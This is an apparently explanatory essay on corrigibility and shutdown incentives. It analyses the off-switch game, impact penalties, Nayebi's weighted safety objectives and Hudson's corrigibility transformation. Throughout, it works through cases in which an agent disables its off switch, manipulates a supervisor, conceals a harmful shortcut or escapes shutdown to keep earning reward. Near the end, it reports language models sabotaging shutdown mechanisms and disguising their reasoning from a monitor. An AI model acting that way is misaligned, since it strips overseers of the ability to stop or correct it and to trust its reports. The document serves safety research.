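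Whether an agent has obeyed a shutdown instruction depends on what counts as shutdown, though not on human values. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous if the agent runs an electricity network, and useless if the agent has handed its work to other agents, as in the subagent objection. Carey and Everitt say that, ideally, an agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. Deciding what counts as responsible brings back some of the difficulty of specifying human values.

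Defenders can reply that these measures require much less than a full account of human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* counts a goal as corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. Engineers can specify a channel and test whether it works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise includes a separate term for access to the off switch. But such a definition doesn't ensure that people know when to use the channel.

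Vigilance is harder to specify than a working channel, but it needs only one comparison, between letting the agent continue and stopping it. A person who stops the agent too often still counts as vigilant. So if shutdown is safe, a designer can use a rough test of whether people are well enough informed and tell them to stop the agent when in doubt. If shutdown is dangerous, a rough test is not enough, and the objection still mostly holds.

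Turner suggests distinguishing informing people from manipulating them by checking whether a person's choice still depends on her goals. If, after talking to the robot, the supervisor would leave it on no matter which of the three parcel goals she had, it has probably manipulated her. This test doesn't require a theory of values, since nobody has to know which goal is right.

It does require a good model of how she would behave with goals she may not have, and a confident agent can be wrong about that too. Suppose the robot believes she would reach the switch in time only 10% of the time. It then calculates that her chances of keeping and returning the parcel are already just 0.1 and 0.05, so disabling the switch appears to take away a negligible 0.018 bits of control instead of 1.17. Heitzig and Potham warn of similar "wishful thinking" in the robot's model of people, and call for independent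 attempts to break their approach.

### Whether the list of goals brings uncertainty back

In the parcel example, the penalty doesn't fade when the robot becomes certain that the supervisor wants delivery. A list of possible goals looks much like uncertainty about what people want, but here the designer gives the three goals equal weight and the robot can't change the weights.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot learns about people's actual goals and weights the sum by its current beliefs. If it is 98% sure she wants delivery and gives the other goals 1% each, disabling the switch lowers her measured power by 0.018 bits instead of 1.17. If the robot also expects her to stop one wanted delivery in ten by mistake, disabling the switch raises her measured power by 0.28 bits. At that error rate, disabling the switch raises her measured power whenever the robot is more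 than about 77% sure she wants delivery. As in the off-switch game, the robot has less reason to preserve the switch as it becomes more confident about what she wants.

Even fixed weights depend on how the designer divides up the goals. If she lists keeping the parcel, returning it, and eight goals that any delivery would satisfy, disabling the switch takes away log₂(9.25/8), or 0.21 bits. The longer list has much the same effect as a strong expectation that people want delivery, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

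Non-obstruction avoids this problem because it requires people to be no worse off for any goal on the list, however many of the other goals are similar. A robot that is 98% sure the supervisor wants the parcel delivered would still fail the test if it stopped the supervisor from keeping it. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list. Turner would leave out torture, for example, and the goal that nobody should ever turn on an AI has to be left out too, because any agent obstructs it. If the robot may remove goals once it is certain that people don't have them, it can remove every goal for which the supervisor would need the switch.

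## Ranking deference and low impact above the task

A designer who has chosen a measure of control still has to decide how much it should count against the task. She could avoid trading one off against the other by ranking the objectives, so that the task counts only once the agent has met its safety requirements. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first released in July 2025, Aran Nayebi uses such a ranking to combine the off-switch game with AUP. The agent has four safety objectives and a task objective, each with its own weight, and the weights are far enough apart that the lower objectives should never outweigh the higher ones.

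### The five objectives

Nayebi starts from the one-round game of Garber and colleagues. In his version, acting at once always includes disabling the switch, and the agent also sends the human a message, which may be empty. The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the α's are weights and the U's are as follows.

| Objective | Value |
|---|---|
| Deference (U₁) | 1 if the agent waits, −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off |
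| Switch access (U₂) | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, falling to −1 if the agent breaks a working switch |
| Truthfulness (U₃) | 1 if every statement in the message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact (U₄) | 0 for no impact, falling to −1 |
| Task (U₅) | between −B and B |

The deference objective simply rewards the agent for waiting, regardless of what the human wants or how sure the agent is about it.

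The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The designer chooses k auxiliary functions, each of which gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The impact of a move is

(1/k) Σᵢ |E∅[uᵢ] − E′[uᵢ]|,

where E′ is the average over the agent's beliefs after its move and the human's reply, and E∅ is the average over its beliefs about what would have happened if it had done nothing. If the only auxiliary function is 1 when a vase is intact, and a move lowers the agent's confidence in the vase from 90% to 60%, the impact is 0.3.

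Ordinary AUP compares Q-values, which measure what the agent could achieve. This formula compares states, so it measures ability only if the designer builds ability into the auxiliary functions. Nayebi does this for the switch, with a function that equals 1 in any state where the human could shut the agent down by answering "off". The switch-access objective uses the same function. Its value doesn't depend on how likely the human is to give that answer, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by disabling the switch early, as it can under ordinary AUP. But an agent that wrongly believes the switch is already broken expects to lose nothing by cutting its cable.

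The formula can also count learning as impact. If the agent is 50% sure the vase is intact and the human's reply then convinces it that the vase is broken, the impact is 0.5 even though nothing in the room has changed.

The definitions changed between versions. In the July 2025 text, the shutdown states include every state that follows when the agent waits and the human answers "off". Under that definition, the switch works everywhere and U₂ can never fall below 0. The version published in February 2026 corrects this by marking each state as on or off, which allows for a switch that fails. It also no longer compares a move with a world frozen in its present state, and instead uses the stepwise inaction baseline, as AUP does.

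### Conditions on the weights

Let c be the size of the smallest impact, other than zero, that any move can have. Besides listing the weights in descending order, Nayebi requires that

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅;
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅;
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

Suppose B is 1 and c is 0.1. The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions, since the right-hand sides are 33.5, 11.5 and 20. These are the smallest whole-number weights that satisfy them when α₅ is 1.

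The weights depend heavily on c. If the smallest impact is 0.001, α₄ has to exceed 2,000 and α₁ 3,000. Beliefs can change by tiny amounts, so c may be very small in practice. The later version suggests rounding every impact up to the next multiple of some number ε. If ε is 0.1 and α₄ is 21, an impact of 0.001 is rounded up to 0.1 and lowers the agent's score by 2.1 points. The task objective can never make up that much, so the agent will give up the task to avoid the impact.

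Nayebi's alternative ignores impact up to a threshold τ and penalises only the excess. With τ at 0.1, the agent could have an impact of 0.09 at every step without penalty. An impact just above τ would also incur almost no penalty, so the threshold alone doesn't guarantee that low impact outranks the task.

### How the proof works

Theorem 1 states that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact, and that it pursues the task only within those limits. Nayebi proves this by taking a policy that breaks one of these requirements, correcting only that fault, and showing that the total score rises even in the worst case. The comparisons below use the weights above.

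| Correction | Lowest score after it | Highest score before it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait instead of acting or switching off | −10 | −11 | 1 |
| Tell the truth instead of lying, while waiting | 34 | 13 | 21 |
| Have no impact instead of 0.1, while waiting and truthful | 55 | 54.9 | 0.1 |

In the first row, an agent that waits earns 34 points for deference. At worst it loses 22 for lying, 21 for impact and 1 on the task, which leaves −10. An agent that acts at once loses 34 points and can earn at most 22 for truthfulness and 1 on the task, which leaves −11. An agent that waits hasn't disabled the switch, so switch access needs no separate comparison and α₂ appears only in the ordering condition.

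The impact penalty therefore only selects among policies under which the agent already waits, and it raises the weight that deference needs. If deference and the task were the only objectives, any α₁ above 1 would be enough to make the agent wait.

The result holds when the agent is confident and the human is unreliable. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi emphasised that the result doesn't depend on how the human behaves. Suppose the parcel robot is certain that the delivery is worth 1 point and that its supervisor will mistakenly refuse the delivery. If the robot waits and tells the truth, it scores 34 + 22 = 56. If it disables the switch and delivers the parcel, it scores at most −34 − 23 + 22 + 1 = −34.

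The deference objective works like a flat 68-point penalty for bypass, the difference between earning 34 and losing 34. In the same talk, Nayebi objects to finite penalties because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh them. His own weights are also finite, but they work in a single round because he limits the task reward.

Theorem 1 treats an agent that waits for the human's answer as meeting the requirement to shut down when asked. Like other results about the off-switch game, it doesn't show that an agent able to ignore the answer would obey it.

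The proof also assumes that the agent can always find a true message that leads to no impact. Suppose instead that an approved delivery has an impact of 0.1 and shutdown has none. Approval then earns the robot 1 point for the task but loses it 2.1 points for impact. The robot would rather be refused, so it would choose the true message most likely to make the supervisor refuse. This gives it an incentive to cause shutdown, which Soares and colleagues say an agent should not have.

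Truthfulness offers limited protection because an empty message contains no false statements. A robot that has taken a harmful shortcut can keep quiet about it and still earn the full 22 points. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message may leave out crucial facts, and relies on the impact objective to handle such omissions. But none of the auxiliary functions he proposes measures what the supervisor knows, so this objective, like AUP, does not detect concealment.

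Waiting also doesn't help a human who approves everything. Nayebi gives an example in which every action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. The agent meets all the requirements of Theorem 1, but a human who always approves ends up with −2. He proves that the result is at least 0 on average if the human is vigilant and shutdown is acceptable, two conditions he takes from Carey and Everitt.

### Removing the reward for waiting

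Without the deference objective, switch access and low impact have to keep the agent from bypassing the human. Let p be the amount by which acting lowers the chance that the switch works, q the extra impact of bypass, and t the impact of the task itself. Assume that shutdown is worth 0 and has no impact. An agent that is certain the task is worth V, and expects a mistaken veto with probability e, then waits when

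α₂p + α₄q ≥ e(α₅V − α₄t).

This is the earlier condition for the off-switch game with Nayebi's weights substituted in. In the one-round game, V is at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1. Disabling a working switch makes p equal to 1 and the left-hand side at least 23. Switch access is therefore enough to make the agent wait, whatever error rate it expects. Low impact would also be enough if breaking the switch counted as an impact, because the smallest possible impact loses the agent 2.1 points.

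The switch-access objective is weaker if the agent doubts that the switch works. If the agent gives the switch a 2% chance of working, disabling it loses only 0.46 points for switch access. An agent that was certain humans would refuse a task worth 1 point would therefore disable the switch, unless the impact objective stopped it.

More commonly, an agent acts without asking and leaves the switch alone. Nayebi's game with many rounds includes this move, but the one-round game doesn't. Here p is 0, and q is also 0 because delivering a parcel without permission has the same physical effects as delivering it with permission. The left-hand side is therefore 0, so the agent asks only if it expects no mistakes. With an error rate of 5% and a task worth 1, asking is worth 0.95 and acting is worth 1. Of the five objectives, only the deference objective then makes the agent ask.

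How much this matters depends on how long the action takes. If a delivery takes 20 moves, the supervisor can use the working switch before the robot arrives, so switch access may be enough. But an agent can delete a file before she can react. An auxiliary function for the file would deter the agent from deleting it, but just as strongly even if she had approved the deletion.

Rewarding every wait can keep the agent from finishing its task, because in the game with many rounds a refusal shuts it down for good. If the supervisor wrongly refuses 1% of the time and the robot asks before each of 200 moves, it has only a 13% chance of finishing.

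### The theorem for many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to a game with many rounds, where later rewards are discounted by a factor γ. A choice made now can affect those rewards, so Nayebi requires each of the three margins to exceed the largest effect it could have on their discounted total. That limit is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. With the weights above, M is 101, so when γ is 0.5 the limit is 202, and the margins of 1, 21 and 0.1 all fall below it.

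Larger weights don't always help. Raising α₁ by 1 raises the first margin by 2, but it also raises the limit by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2 when γ is ½ or more. In that range, Nayebi writes, the designer has to clip the later rewards. The third margin has a stricter condition, that γ be below c/(2 + c), which is 1/3 even if c, the smallest impact, is 1.

The true bound is stricter, because Nayebi's calculation raises α₄ without raising the weights above it. The conditions require α₂ and α₃ to exceed α₄, and α₁ to exceed 1.5α₄, so M is more than 4.5α₄. Since the third margin is less than cα₄, it can exceed the limit only if c is greater than 9γ/(1 − γ), or equivalently, if γ is less than c/(9 + c).

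| Smallest impact (c) | Nayebi's bound on γ | Bound with all weights in order | Bound when the first margin must hold too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

With the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, γ must be below about 0.0005. Even an agent with a γ of 0.09 gives the next round less than a tenth of the weight of the present one, so it has little to lose from shutdown. The agents that Turner and colleagues tested in Correction had a γ of 0.996.

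The proof gives no details of the clipping. Capping the total reward in every round between −C and C wouldn't be enough. No margin could then exceed 2C, but later rounds could still change the score by as much as 2Cγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2C when γ is ½ or more. Capping only the later rewards would work, but it would amount to making the agent more short-sighted.

The restriction on γ is partly a product of the worst-case proof, but the same weights can also make a far-sighted agent escape. Suppose the supervisor is about to switch the agent off, and an agent that is off earns nothing. If the agent waits, it scores 56 points this round and nothing afterwards. If it disables the switch and acts, it scores −55 in the worst case. From the next round on, it can ask permission before every action, using a switch that no longer works, and earn 56 points each time for deference and truthfulness.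 Escaping gives the higher total when γ is above about 0.66. The agent then resists shutdown so that it can keep earning its reward for deference. (If an agent that was off still earned 22 points a round for making no false statements, the threshold would be about 0.77.)

A designer could fix this by giving the agent 0 for waiting and for telling the truth, and penalising it only for bypass and lies. The agent would then lose only task reward by being shut down. With B at 1 and γ at 0.996, staying on could gain it at most 500 points of task reward, so an α₁ above 500 would be enough, provided that waiting had no impact. The February 2026 version doesn't make this change, and its margins are unchanged.

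Theorem 3 also promises less than it first appears to:

- **Failure.** The bound on the chance that the agent ever breaks a safety requirement is proportional to the errors in its objectives and planning, but it is multiplied by a factor that grows by 1/γ each round. At γ = 0.09, that factor is nearly 3 billion after ten rounds.
- **Loss of control.** Nayebi represents the gradual loss of oversight by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the agent breaks no safety requirement, his bound on the chance that the meter gets close to 1 is about 95% over ten rounds and 99.5% over a hundred.
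- **Benefit to the human.** This guarantee requires the lowest average task utility in any safe situation to be at least B, which is also the highest value possible. When the two are equal, the formula allows no error at all.

Errors matter even in a single round, where the bound on the chance of failure is about 11 times the total error for the weights above. The paper's abstract describes the error in each learned objective as an average (mean squared error), but the theorems require the error to be small in every possible situation. A learned objective could have a low average error and still be badly wrong in a rare situation, such as somebody reaching for the switch.

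Nayebi requires any subagent created through a special "spawn" action to inherit the same five objectives. This helps if the spawn action is the only way to build a subagent, but Armstrong's boulder wouldn't involve that action. Nayebi also considers agents whose objectives an attacker has altered. He proves that no program can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever break the safety requirements, although a verifier can check a limited number of steps by simulation.

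### Finite weights and strict ranking

With finite weights, a large enough task reward can still outweigh the other terms. Suppose training has led the parcel robot to value the delivery at far more than the 1 point its designer intended. If the robot is certain that a request would be refused, it will act without asking once the delivery is worth more than 68 points, though it will still leave the switch alone. Under a lexicographic ranking, no task reward would be high enough to make it do this.

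Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a shutdown instruction needs this kind of priority. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains will exceed any large one. If a robot adds a fixed value for shutdown to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh shutdown, and a task worth too little will give the robot a reason to shut down unasked. They therefore make the value of shutdown depend on the instruction. When a person says "shut down", obeying has to be infinitely more valuable than anything the robot could gain by evading the order.

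They also suggest giving a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator, strict priority over what users ask. In an experiment they describe, Schlatter and colleagues found that several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's prompt. Labelling an instruction as more important evidently doesn't give a trained model an objective that strictly prioritises it.

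Nayebi argues that his weights have the same effect as a lexicographic ranking and so fall outside his own proof that no single reward can meet all the demands of Soares and colleagues. But a weighted sum is still a single reward. The proof concerns environments in which the agent can replace all its later rewards with a number more than twice as high as any it could otherwise earn. An agent maximising Nayebi's weighted sum would also make that replacement. His theorems avoid the problem because the agent in his game cannot do this.

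Strict ranking also has a serious drawback, because a lower objective counts only when the higher ones are exactly tied. Suppose the robot's usual route passes the off switch's cable, which lowers the chance that the switch works by one in a billion. Another route avoids the cable but takes a day longer. If switch access strictly outranks the task, the robot takes the longer route. If every route carries some risk, it chooses the one with the least, even if that means never delivering the parcel. If switch access instead has a weight of 23, the same risk loses the robot 0.000000023 points, and it takes the usual route.

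Finite weights can also be too lenient in the same situation. A 4% chance of breaking the switch lowers the robot's expected score by 0.92 points. If the impact objective didn't register the danger, the robot would propose a route with that risk for a delivery worth 1 point. Nayebi's third condition prevents small impacts from being traded for task reward, but he has no such condition for switch access. He doesn't need one in the one-round game because he assumes a waiting agent leaves the switch intact. In practice, a supervisor can approve an action without knowing it might damage the switch.

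The drawback of strict ranking is mild for objectives with few possible values. In a single round, the agent either waits or doesn't, so all policies that wait are tied on deference and the agent can choose between them by how well they do the task. Over many rounds, the agent must also consider the chance that it will keep deferring, and two plans will almost never have exactly the same chance. If the agent has to learn these chances from data, it may estimate 0.999998 for one plan and 0.999997 for another, and then choose between them because of an estimation error.

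Strict ranking also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to escape shutdown to keep earning the reward for deference. Suppose the agent ranks plans first by their discounted total of U₁. Accepting a certain shutdown is worth 1. Disabling the switch and then asking permission in every later round is worth −1 + γ/(1 − γ), which is higher when γ is above 2/3. With either weights or a ranking, the designer has to avoid giving the agent a reward for deference that it can collect only while it is on.

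### A goal that already includes the value of refusing

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (October 2025) needs neither an impact penalty nor reward uncertainty, because it changes the goal itself.

The main example resembles the Safe Interruptibility gridworld, but the tile on the agent's route may trigger a shutdown request, and the button prevents such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the direct route takes four moves and the route via the button takes six, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a 50% chance of a request. If the agent can refuse requests, it takes the direct route and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent goes via the button. If she rewards the agent for each request it accepts, it may circle back to trigger more of them.

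Hudson first gives the agent a free choice, with every action, between accepting and refusing any request that arrives. Since refusing costs nothing, there is no longer any reason to go out of the way to press the button. Each action then earns the score that the original goal predicts for it *if the agent refuses*, whether or not it actually refuses. Choosing to accept adds a small bonus, δ:

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ.

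| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Direct route, accept | 3.65 | 7.29 + δ |
| Via the button, refuse | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Via the button, accept | 5.90 | 5.90 + δ |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It earns δ for choosing to accept even if no request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

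The transformed goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent considers only its immediate reward. It can still plan ahead, because the Q-value includes the later consequences under the original goal. But collecting δ again in future rounds counts for nothing, which avoids the problem that arises when Nayebi's agent earns a reward for every wait. Accepting is better than refusing by exactly δ whatever the stakes, even if the target is worth a million points.

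Hudson's agent accepts corrections to its goal, but Nayebi's may resist some of them. Nayebi suggests an auxiliary function that equals 1 as long as the agent's objectives and weights stay the same, to deter the agent from changing them or getting people to change them. With the later baseline, the agent isn't penalised for a correction that people would have made anyway. But it may be penalised if people correct its objectives because it pointed out a fault in them.

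The transformation has a weakness when preventing shutdown has no downside for the agent. If the button is on the direct route, pressing it doesn't delay the agent, so pressing and not pressing are tied. In a footnote, Hudson advises designers to make sure that interfering with the update channel always has at least a slight downside for the agent. Even a very small impact penalty would break the tie if it applied to pressing the button. AUP's penalty might not apply. If its Q-values are also computed on the assumption that the agent can refuse shutdown, pressing the button doesn't change what the agent can attain. A penalty for reducing switch access would apply, because it depends on what the human can do.

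The agent also has to predict how well it would do if it refused. It can't learn this entirely from experience unless somebody lets it refuse, which is much safer in a simulation than in the real world. Subagents are also still a problem. Hudson extends the method to cover them by assuming that the designer can identify every action that would create an agent that doesn't accept correction. That comes close to assuming the designer has the general definition of a subagent that Armstrong doubted anyone could give.

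Finally, training an agent on the transformed reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will adopt it as a goal. In a reply to a comment on the forum post *defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson argues that the transformed reward consistently reinforces corrigible behaviour whether or not a model is pursuing a goal. This improves on a reward that sometimes favours resistance, but the reinforcement covers only situations that come up in training. The paper also tests language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts, which greatly reduced how often they disguised their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.
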